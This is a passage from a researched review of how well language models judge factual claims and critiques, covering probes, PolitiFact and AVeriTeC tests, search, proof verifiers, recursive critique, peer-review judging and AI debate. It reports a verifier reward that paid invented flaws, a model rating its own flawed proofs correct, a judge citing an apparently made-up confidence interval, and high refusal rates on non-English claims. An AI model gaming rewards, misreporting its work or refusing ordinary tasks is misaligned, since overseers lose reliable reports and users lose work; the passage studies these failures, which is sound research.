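Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine datasets, using three small open models. They trained the probes only on claims from PopQA, which covers questions such as who somebody's father was or what sport a person plays. The other eight datasets therefore tested whether the probes also work on new kinds of claims.

Averaged over the datasets and models, INTRA had a ROC-AUC of 73.3. Asking the models for a verdict scored 72.0 and took about four times as long. Adding five search results to the prompt raised that score to 77.5. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, reached 84.0 without search, so using a better model raised the score more than improving how a small one was read.

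These averages hide a large gap between kinds of claim. The first three columns of scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Claims | Asking | INTRA | Asking with search | Asking GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences about cities | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| PopQA | 72.8 | 89.3 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| AVeriTeC: real claims from fact-checkers | 62.9 | 66.7 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| X-Fact: fact-checked claims in 25 languages | 51.9 | 57.1 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
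| Average of all nine datasets | 74.7 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 84.0 |

A probe cannot replace search for contested posts, even though INTRA and asking with search have the same average on this model. On AVeriTeC and X-Fact, the datasets closest to what people argue about online, search beat INTRA by 8 and 16 points. INTRA's average is high partly because it includes PopQA, the dataset INTRA trained on, and template sentences that even the simplest methods handle well. Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that researchers have used the template datasets so often that the methods they design now happen to suit those datasets.

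When Vazhentsev and colleagues asked for verdicts on claims in languages other than English, up to 58% of the replies were refusals or something similar. The methods that needed no written reply still produced scores, but none was best in every language. For example, INTRA did best in Georgian, while perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities, did best in Tamil.

A probe's score also may not show what a model has stored. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticises three assumptions common in this research. Many probes read only the last token, although the decisive word may come earlier. INTRA avoids this by pooling. Most probes also treat truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one scale, and learn from labels that describe the world instead of what the model learned about it. Both of these criticisms apply to INTRA's training labels.

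The assumption of a single scale matters most for a judge that should be able to abstain. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model can have learned whether this is true, but a probe with two labels must place it somewhere between true and false, sometimes with high confidence. They tested 16 open models and found a third signal, distinct from those for true and false, when a model had no information either way. They also warn that a probe's score is not a calibrated probability. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model has little support for the claim, or that the probe cannot read the model. INTRA's ROC-AUC measures ranking, so it does not distinguish between these cases.

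### Political claims

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates politicians' statements and social media posts as True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or "Pants on Fire", its label for false claims that are also ridiculous. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek could reproduce these ratings for more than 6,000 claims. Each model received the claim and the name of the person or platform it came from, and could also answer "Not enough information".

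From memory, the standard models had a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average than comparable models that do not, and the best of them, OpenAI's o1, reached 0.38. GPT-4o's label matched PolitiFact's for 27% of the claims. PolitiFact had rated 31% of them False, so always answering "False" would have matched more often, though with a macro F1 of only 0.08. Some of GPT-4o's misses may have been sensible abstentions, since "Not enough information" could never match a PolitiFact rating.

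The six-point scale also makes the task harder than most readers need it to be. A model that answers "Mostly False" when PolitiFact's rating is "False" gets no credit, although either answer would tell a reader not to rely on the claim. Choosing between neighbouring labels requires knowing PolitiFact's conventions as well as the facts. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 was right about nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims after the researchers merged the labels into true and false. The low scores are therefore good evidence that these models could not reproduce professional ratings from memory, but not that they were wrong about the basic facts 70% or 80% of the time.

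DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database they had built. Macro F1 rose to as much as 0.90 for the standard models, 0.91 for o1 and 0.92 for GPT-4o with search. They concluded that these models are limited mainly by "whether they have access to the right information", not by how they reason about it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary for general readers, also credits "high-quality, curated evidence".

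But each of those summaries ended with PolitiFact's rating of the claim. For 98% of the claims, the six summaries in the prompt included the one about that claim. For those claims, the model only had to find the right summary and copy its rating. A score of 0.90 on this task mostly measures reading, and we can learn little from it about whether a model could have reached the rating from the evidence.

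Not every model could reliably read off a rating it was given. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model tested, never scored above 0.44 even with the ratings supplied. GPT-4o with search correctly labelled only 64% of the "Pants on Fire" claims, apparently because it labelled many of the others "False". Removing the rating from the end of each summary would not have been enough to test independent judgement, because DeVerna and colleagues had told the model that wrote the summaries to focus on each article's main conclusion. A better test would supply the documents that PolitiFact's reporters consulted, but not the article they wrote.

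The results for ordinary web search have a milder version of this problem. Search raised GPT-4o's macro F1 from 0.26 to 0.76, but 46% of its replies linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim. Relying on an existing fact-check is a reasonable way to check an old claim, but it will not work for a post published this morning, because nobody has written the fact-check yet.

### Search without the answer

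*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) came closer to testing whether a model can work out a verdict from evidence. Its system plans web searches, summarises the results, searches again if something is missing, and gives a verdict. It uses only documents published before the claim's recorded publication date, which should rule out the fact-check itself. The paper tested the system on 500 AVeriTeC claims with four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence.

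ClaimCheck's verdict was right for 76.4% of the claims. Without evidence, GPT-4o was right for 53.2% and GPT-4o mini for 46.8%. The fairest comparison is with Qwen3-4B, the small model ClaimCheck runs on, which was right for 52.0% without evidence. Search and the steps around it therefore added about 24 percentage points.

Fact-checkers had refuted 61.0% of these claims, so always answering "refuted" would have produced more correct verdicts than any of the three models did without evidence. The models may still have had relevant knowledge, because they also tried to identify the other three kinds of claim.

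Reasoning mattered much more in ClaimCheck than in the PolitiFact test. On 100 claims, the system was right 75% of the time with its reasoning mode on at every step and 54% with it off. One explanation is that reasoning helps a model compare and combine documents but cannot supply a missing fact. The two studies used different models and claims, and 100 claims is a small sample, so the contrast is only weak evidence for this explanation.

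### Why memory fails

The most obvious cause is that a model may treat the absence of a recent event from its memory as evidence that the event did not happen. RoastMyPost, a tool that reviews blog posts with language models, made this mistake when it claimed that recent models did not exist. A judge would make the same mistake if it rejected a critic's report of a retraction last month because it had no record of one.

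But recency explains only part of the poor results. DeVerna and colleagues broke down the models' scores by the year of each fact-check, from 2007 to 2024, and found little change over time. Many of the claims were years older than the models, so the relevant facts had time to enter the training data, but the models still could not reproduce the ratings.

Local facts are difficult even when they are old enough to be in the training data, because few people write about them. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had two models write news stories with deliberate errors and then tested how well the models judged the individual claims. One local claim was that Watertown, Massachusetts, would host a free rave at Arsenal Park. On the stories it had written itself, GPT-4o failed to give a correct and properly explained verdict on 80% of local claims, compared with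 39% of national or international ones. Most of these failures were abstentions. The spring net distribution in the bed-net dispute is also a local fact.

Claims about obscure people and things cause similar trouble. Vazhentsev and colleagues grouped the PopQA claims by how often people viewed the relevant Wikipedia pages. Sequence probability worked better for popular subjects and failed for the rarest, as expected, since it gives familiar text higher scores. INTRA did best at every level of popularity.

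Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, studied how models handle obscure subjects by having them write an encyclopedia from memory. Each model started with an article about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles about the subjects it had linked to, and repeated the process. They checked a sample of GPT-5-mini's claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. These sources supported 94.0% of the claims in articles one link from the start, but only 56.0% in articles six links away. The share of claims that the sources contradicted stayed at 2% or less, while the share that could not be verified rose from 4% to 43%.

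These results are more favourable than the PolitiFact results, but the task was easier in that GPT-5-mini could choose what to write about each subject and leave out whatever it had not learned. A judge has to assess whatever claims the critic makes. Many of the unverifiable claims may also be invented, since obscure claims are hard to check whether they are true or false.

A model can also misjudge a claim when it has seen plenty of text on the subject, because training teaches it to predict what people write, and people often repeat mistakes. Suppose 300 articles cited the bed-net trial before the journal retracted it, and only the journal's notice and two blog posts mention the retraction. Even a model trained on all of these texts may recall the trial as sound. Sequence probability is especially vulnerable to popular falsehoods because they are familiar sentences. More training on the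 same kind of text might not help.

### When search makes verdicts worse

Search can fill gaps in a model's memory, but it can also lead the model to give a verdict when it should abstain. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 697 claims from stories it had written, first from memory and then with search results. They counted a verdict as right only if any accompanying explanation was also correct. This table omits a few verdicts that were right for the wrong reason.

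| Claims | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 697, from memory | 49% | 5% | 45% |
| All 697, with search | 69% | 13% | 16% |
| 165 true claims, from memory | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| 165 true claims, with search | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| 532 false claims, from memory | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| 532 false claims, with search | 70% | 13% | 16% |

Overall, search cut GPT-4o's abstentions by almost two-thirds. It produced many more correct verdicts but also nearly tripled the number of wrong ones. Among the claims on which GPT-4o gave a verdict, the share it got wrong rose from 9% to 16%, so a user who saw only the verdicts would have had less reason to trust each one.

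Search made GPT-4o worse in every respect at judging true claims. It had been right about most of them from memory, then changed its answer or abstained after searching. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing. They suggest that finding no results may have led GPT-4o to guess that the claim was false. That guess would usually have been right in this test, because three-quarters of the claims were false, but it would cause far more errors in a setting where most claims are true.

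The quality of the search tool matters too. In the PolitiFact study, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly lower with search than without it, and included a web address in only 14 of its more than 6,000 replies. Even with the curated summaries, models were poor at abstaining when they lacked evidence. DeVerna and colleagues held that a model should abstain when the matching summary was missing from its prompt, but models often gave a rating anyway, and often abstained when the summary was there. This standard is a little strict, since a model might be able to rate a claim correctly without the summary.

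When one model gives more right verdicts than another but also more wrong ones, the choice between them depends on how bad a wrong verdict is. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a collection of 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the claims it classified but declined to classify 43%. Llama 3.1 8B was right about 63% and declined only 10%. Out of 100 claims, GPT-4o would therefore give about 42 right and 15 wrong verdicts, and Llama about 56 right and 33 wrong. Llama is the better choice for getting as many right verdicts as possible, but if each right verdict counts as +1 and each wrong one as −2, GPT-4o is better, with a score of 12 (42 − 30) against Llama's −10 (56 − 66).

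All five models also misjudged claims worded as facts more often than claims worded as opinions. This weakens the case for having a model judge factual objections and leaving the rest to people.

### Current models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The best recent evidence about their memory comes from *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 expert-level questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and engineering, and software, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. Models answer without search. The main score, called the index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't lower it. A model that answers every question and gets half right scores 0, the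 same as a model that never answers.

In the latest standings, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the most right answers, at 68%, but subtracting its index from this figure implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. It abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 10%, so when it did not get a question right, it was wrong about two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon leads because it gives fewer wrong answers. It is not among the top three for right answers, where third place is 66%, so it was wrong on at most about 12% of the questions.

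Progress in 2026 has been fast. In Artificial Analysis's standings from about April, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first with an index of 33. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the most right answers, at 57%, but an index of only 20, which implies that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined very few. Artificial Analysis (2025) found a similar split when it launched the benchmark. xAI's Grok 4 had the most right answers, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right.

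A low hallucination rate can be misleading by itself, because a model can achieve one by declining almost every question it cannot answer, even if it can answer hardly any. In an earlier 2026 ranking, Artificial Analysis placed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, first on this measure with a rate of 1%. Anyone choosing a judge needs to see the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together.

The index also rewards a model for answering whenever its probability p of being right is above 50%, because answering adds p − (1 − p) to its expected score. A judge of public criticism should often be more careful. If wrongly accusing an author of citing a retracted trial is four times as bad as a correct verdict is good, the expected gain is p − 4(1 − p), and the judge should answer only when p is above 80%.

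A judge needs well-calibrated confidence to follow such a rule or to pass its doubtful cases to a person. AA-Omniscience measures whether models abstain, which is related to calibration but different from it. A model could abstain at a sensible rate and still be wrong in half the cases where it claims to be 80% sure. Its developers could also make it abstain more often without making it better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

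Recalling an answer is also different from judging a claim. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes another test of memory, with 1,000 questions whose answers are mostly dates, people, numbers or places. The questions were originally chosen to be difficult for GPT-4, so a score on the test does not estimate how often a model is right about ordinary facts. The test also does not measure whether a model can recognise when a politician's statistic is accurate but leaves out something important, which is the kind of claim PolitiFact's middle ratings are for.

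The recent results still make some older findings poor guides to current systems. The scores of 0.1 to 0.3 on the PolitiFact test, and the AVeriTeC results that were worse than always answering "refuted", come from GPT-4o and its contemporaries. A leading model in late 2026 may not do as badly, but it can't be assumed to do well either, because AA-Omniscience tests professional knowledge, not contested political claims. Researchers would have to repeat the older tests on current models to find out.

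Better recall does not remove the other causes of failure. A closed-book judge should return "unresolved" for claims about events too recent or too local to appear in its training data, however well it scores on a benchmark.

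## Telling a sound critique from a persuasive one

A judge that has every fact it needs can still misjudge a critique, because deciding whether an objection holds is a different task from answering the question in dispute or writing an objection. A model might correctly estimate that $2 million of bed nets would avert about 250 deaths, then approve a critic who reached the same number by misreading the post. A model that writes good critiques may fail to notice that someone else's critique attacks a sentence the author never wrote. However impressive the critic sounds, the judge has to follow the critic's reasoning and check whether the target contains the alleged fault.

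### Checking the flaws in a proof

Mathematics is the easiest place to study this task. A proof states its assumptions and steps, so someone who knows the subject can judge an objection to it without looking anything up. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to judge such objections. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0.

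They then trained a verifier, a model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds and gives a score on the same scale. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the mathematicians gave a proof the score s and the verifier gave it s′, the reward was:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

The reward in this formula depends only on the score, so training does nothing to discourage invented flaws. Suppose a proof omits one case and the mathematicians score it 0.5. A verifier that also scores it 0.5 gets the full reward of 1, even if its critique lists a division by zero in line 3, where there is no division.

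Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second check, which they call meta-verification. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's analyses on whether the listed flaws existed and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings, and its rating became part of the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. If the meta-verifier rates the analysis 0 because line 3 contains no division, the verifier's reward falls from 1 to 0.

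After this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were no more accurate than before. A test that only compares an AI judge's verdicts with an answer key would miss this kind of improvement, because it ignores the judge's reasons. However, the 0.96 figure may be somewhat inflated, because it comes from the meta-verifier, whose ratings the verifier had learned to raise.

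The two checks together could also replace human labelling. For each new proof, the verifier produced many separate analyses, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the flaws in each one were real. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real flaw, it received a score of 1. Shao and colleagues discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. They used no human labels in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

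The final model both wrote and checked proofs. For the hardest problems, it kept a pool of 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the best. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Every proof the experts accepted in full had passed all 64 checks.

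Repeated checking works well when the checks fail independently. If a single check has only a 10% chance of catching a certain flaw, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is 0.9 to the 64th power, or about 0.1%. But 64 runs of one model are not fully independent. If the model never detects a certain kind of mistake, a proof that contains it will pass every time.

### Critiques of critiques

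Meta-verification assumes that checking an objection is easier than finding one. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on people. 32 graduates were given multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 for each subject. Some participants only answered the questions. Others saw two people's answers and reasoning, criticised them and then gave their own answer. At the next level, participants also saw two of these critiques, criticised those critiques and then answered.

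A critique of critiques uses the work of five people: two who answer, two who criticise and one who decides. A fair test therefore compares it with a majority vote among five people who answer separately.

| Questions | One answer | Majority of five answers | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
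| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 85.9% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |

Critique beat voting in every subject, but by much less than the first column suggests. In mathematics the advantage falls from 24 points to 9. On the figure puzzles it falls from 15 points to less than 2, which is one question out of 64. Wen and colleagues also tried a third level of critique in two subjects. In mathematics it raised accuracy to 93.8%, compared with 85.9% for a vote among seven answers.

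Wen and colleagues also tested whether people could supervise a model that was better than they were at the task. On hard mathematics questions, participants working alone were right 43.8% of the time, and the model Qwen2.5-72B was right 63.3% of the time. Participants who read two of the model's answers reached 68.8%, and those who also read its critiques of those answers reached 70.3%. With another level of critique, they fell to 65.6%. The experiment covered two models and two exams, and in three of the four combinations people did worse with the extra level than without it. There were so few questions that the differences between levels may be noise, but the results give no reason to expect that adding levels will keep helping.

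Models gained much less from criticising themselves. Qwen2.5 14B gave the right answer 55.5% of the time when it saw one right and one wrong answer, 98.4% when both were right, and 1.1% when both were wrong. It mostly repeated whatever the two answers agreed on. Gemma2 9B, another small model, gave the right answer 13.6% of the time after seeing two wrong ones, but it also gave a wrong answer in more than a third of the cases where both were right.

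At every level, participants and models had to answer an exam question, not judge whether a particular objection was sound. A person can choose the right answer even after reading two bad critiques. The experiments are therefore good evidence that critiques help people find answers, but weaker evidence that people can tell which critiques are sound.

### Planted bugs and self-correction

Interest in model-written critiques grew in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compares its critiques with those of contractors who did similar work for ChatGPT. The researchers used code with deliberately inserted bugs, so they knew what a good critic should find. Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught many more bugs than the contractors did, and the contractors who rated the critiques clearly preferred CriticGPT's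 to human ones. The human critics spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, but some lacked the specialist knowledge it required, so they were not the best available.

Neither of these measures counts the bugs that a critic invents. A critic that reported a bug on every line would catch every inserted bug. A contractor who can't tell a real bug from an imaginary one may also prefer the critique that looks more thorough. Programmers can often check whether a bug is real by running the code, but a critique of a post about bed nets can't be checked that way.

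*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse when they tried. A user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" is therefore not getting an independent second opinion.

Later work makes that paper's title look too strong. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into the written reasoning of several open-weight models. The models showed a robust ability to correct these errors as they continued writing, even without special training in long reasoning. But inserted errors may be easier for a model to spot than its own, because its own were plausible enough for it to generate.

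Training can also help. When Shao and colleagues asked their model to write a proof and assess it together, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They then rewarded it for honest self-assessment as well as for good proofs. Afterwards, the proofs it rated highest of its own attempts were much better than its average attempt, and it could usually identify the real flaws in proofs it had failed to complete. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because the model still had outside feedback. It learned what counts as a flaw from mathematicians' scores during training, instead of getting feedback during the conversation.

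### Criticisms of scientific papers

Peer review resembles an online dispute more than a proof does. Reviewers write their criticisms in ordinary prose, these can be checked against the paper, and other experts can say which ones hold. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) describes earlier results in this area as uneven, with models doing well on some reviewing tasks but still limited in giving critical feedback and judging novelty.

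Even expert critics who have the text in front of them misread it fairly often. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in peer review. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours labelling 657 points from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses reviewers listed were wrong or had a false premise, and that the papers already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions.

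Eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then tried to identify the misinformed points, with F1 scores from 0.38 to 0.48. They did worst on bare claims, which are criticisms without a supporting reason, and two models correctly identified none of the misinformed claims. The students also disagreed among themselves, with a median alpha of 0.49 across groups.

Models did better on criticisms that gave reasons when they judged each premise separately. Ryu and colleagues had a model write out all the premises of a criticism, including the unstated ones, and translate them into formal logic. A program then checked whether the premises implied the conclusion, and the model tried again if they didn't. A further check compared the reconstruction with what the reviewer had written. The judge then rated each premise, and the criticism counted as misinformed if any premise was false.

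GPT-5's F1 score on these criticisms was 0.48 with this method, compared with 0.22 when it judged each criticism as a whole. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the human labels also changed from one rating of the whole criticism to separate ratings of its premises. The rule about a single false premise is also strict, since a critic who offers two independent reasons may still have a good argument if one is wrong. But the method shows what the judge should check. If a critic writes, "The government has already distributed nets, so your programme is pointless," the reconstruction would include the unstated premise that nearly every household received a net.

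Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, ran a larger study with stronger models. They recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper met all three criteria, compared with 48.2% for the paper's best human reviewer. But a smaller share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, 86.2% compared with 92.3% for the human.

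Kim and colleagues then tested three newer models as judges of 908 criticisms that two experts had each rated. The models could open the paper, its figures and its code, and search the web. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first expert on whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the second expert did (85.8%). GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 82% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI judges agree with human experts almost as often as the experts agree with each other.

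That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the experts accepted most of the criticisms. Of the 908 criticisms, both experts accepted 743, both rejected 36, and they disagreed on 129. A judge that approved all of them without reading them would have agreed with the experts 89% of the time, averaged over the two, which is more often than any of the models did.

The most useful measure of a judge is how well it picks out bad criticisms. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 criticisms that both experts rejected, and rejected 41 of the 743 that both accepted. Of its 64 rejections among the criticisms on which the experts agreed, only 23 were right. An author who used it to decide which criticisms to ignore would have ignored almost two sound ones for every unsound one. These counts are approximate, because its overall rate of agreement with the experts implies more errors than Kim and colleagues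 list.

They attribute the 41 wrong rejections to what they call the "partial-evidence trap". One reviewer asked that a paper consistently report the number of patients or samples for each analysis. GPT-5.4 rejected the whole objection because the paper usually reported these numbers. Both experts accepted the objection, because the reviewer had asked for consistency. A judge of the bed-net dispute would make the same mistake if it decided that the post had dealt with diminishing returns because it contained the words "costs may vary".

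*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes a checker with rules that guard against some of these errors. To reject a criticism as refuted, the checker has to quote a passage of at least eight words that answers it, and software confirms that the passage is in the paper. To accept a criticism as valid, it has to name at least three terms it looked for. It can also answer "unclear", or "partial" when the paper contains something related but not a full answer. The quotation rule prevents the checker from inventing a passage, but it still has to decide whether a real passage answers the objection.

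Judging a criticism sometimes requires knowing norms of the field that the paper doesn't state. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study most often complained that AI reviewers did not know what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper lacked the detail outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because CERN, the laboratory where the experiment took place, keeps such material internal. This shows what physicists expect of each other, but one could reply that the norm itself may be bad and that an outsider is well placed to criticise it.

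Judges also have to decide how much a criticism matters, and the experts agreed on this only 59.9% of the time. The three models agreed with the first expert on 54% to 57% of the criticisms, but with each other on 85% to 89%. A user who gets the same answer from three AI judges should not count it as three independent opinions.

### What sways an AI judge

Kim and colleagues examined GPT-5.4's errors one by one, and many of them had little to do with the substance of the objection.

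Technical wording made weak objections more convincing to GPT-5.4. An AI reviewer claimed that a paper's method was "mathematically impossible due to the identifiability problem inherent in compositional data". The problem is real, but the paper had dealt with it, and both experts rejected the objection. GPT-5.4 accepted it. In another case, GPT-5.4 defended a bad objection by citing a confidence interval whose lower bound was above its upper bound, a detail it seems to have made up. Informal wording had the opposite effect. When asked whether a study was reproducible, a human reviewer wrote "no really" and blamed the limited data. Both experts accepted the comment, but GPT-5.4 rejected it as vague and misdirected.

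These errors do not establish that GPT-5.4 prefers criticisms written by AI models. Ten of the 13 bad objections it accepted came from AI reviewers, who wrote only 37% of the criticisms in the test, but AI reviewers may also have written most of the 36 bad objections, which would explain the high share. Human reviewers wrote 29 of the 41 good objections it rejected (71%), not far above their 63% share of the whole set. The evidence that it favours its own model family is mixed. GPT-5.4 was more accurate about whether GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct than about those of AI reviewers in general (90.0% against 85.3%), but less accurate about whether they mattered (52.5% against 59.4%). Accuracy is also an indirect measure of favouritism, because a judge biased towards a critic who is usually right can still score well.

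Brevity can count against an objection. In 13 cases, GPT-5.4 judged that the objection needed more evidence when both experts were satisfied. One reviewer had pointed out that the authors checked their predictions on only 20 of 1,000 liquids, and recommended checking at least 20% of them. GPT-5.4 faulted the reviewer for not justifying the 20% figure. The experts thought it was enough to point to a gap that anyone could verify in the paper. These cases don't separate the effect of length from that of detail, but they suggest that a critic can gain an advantage by spelling out what an expert would accept without explanation.

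The order of the objections can matter when a model assesses them in one conversation. One set of reviews included comments that seemed to be about a different paper. Once GPT-5.4 had classified a reviewer's comments as being about the wrong paper, it dismissed that reviewer's later objections in almost identical words, including sound ones about the right paper. Kim and colleagues suggest judging each objection separately. A user can also reorder the objections and see whether any verdicts change, or rewrite a technical objection in plain words and ask again.

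A judge may also give in to a confident reply. Ryu and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4 the responses that authors had written to their reviewers. On criticisms backed by reasons, the model's F1 score rose from 0.40 to 0.49, which suggests that it used the replies mainly as evidence. On bare claims, the score fell from 0.22 to 0.13, and Ryu and colleagues think the authors' bias influenced the model. However, another measure of agreement on the same claims improved, so the drop is weak evidence that the model gave in to the authors. A clearer test would use replies that the researchers know to be wrong.

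### Debate between two models

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran such a test and also tried a remedy. They asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Each participant first gave an answer and a confidence level. In one condition, they then questioned a single AI adviser, which was randomly assigned to argue for "true" or "false". In the other, two AI debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question both. GPT-4o played all the AI roles and had reference sources to cite.

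The single adviser was very persuasive. In 140 sessions, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to a participant who had started with the right one, and in about half of those sessions the participant ended up wrong. An AI judge did no better. After hearing a single adviser, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of a judge that always believed the adviser.

Debate helped both people and models.

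| Judges | Before the debate | After the debate | Before the single adviser | After the single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The advantage of debate was large for participants with mainstream views, but for sceptical participants it was under five points and could have been due to chance. Among AI judges, Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.7% after a debate and GPT-4o reached 69.8%, about the same as the human participants. GPT-4o reached 78.5% when the researchers told it to judge as a person with a particular background and beliefs, and told the debaters about that person.

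Participants' confidence was also more realistic after debates than after sessions with the single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with the single adviser. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so participants did slightly better than that after debates and worse after hearing the single adviser.

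The comparison favours debate because the researchers told the single adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a chatbot that someone consults about a post is usually meant to give the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that debate protects judges from a misleading adviser better than questioning that adviser does, but not that debate is better than one model's honest assessment. Results on other tasks vary. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-expert judges of debates reached 88% accuracy on difficult reading questions, while Wen and colleagues cite an evaluation that found limited benefits from debate on a wider range of reasoning tasks.

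Debate also forces each side to defend a whole answer, which suits a claim that is either true or false. But a critique often contains one good objection and one bad one, or an objection that is correct but overstated. Wen and colleagues point out that a judge of critiques, unlike the judge of a debate, can reject both sides or accept what they agree on. Debating each premise of a critique separately is therefore better than debating the whole critique at once.

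The debaters' sources also matter. If two models debate from memory whether the journal retracted the bed-net trial, the judge can ask both for details, but either could invent a date and a reason for the retraction, and the judge could not check either answer.

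## Whether a model's verdict deserves deference

Readers often cannot check a model's verdict themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the bed-net critic is right may have no access to the journal and may not know enough statistics to follow the argument. If they accept the answer anyway, they are deferring to the chatbot.

A verdict can be true, come from a reliable process, rest on good reasons, or have someone accountable vouching for it, and it can have one of these merits without the others. A guess can be true by luck. A thermometer reading is usually right but comes with no explanation. A doctor who vouches for a diagnosis will answer questions about it and lose credibility if it is wrong. A reader who can't tell whether a verdict is true has to look for evidence in the process, the reasons or the person who vouches for it.

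### How models and people rated the news

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, investigated whether models that agree with experts also judge as experts do. They had six models label 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages, without defining either word. They compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, whose staff rate news sites against written standards.

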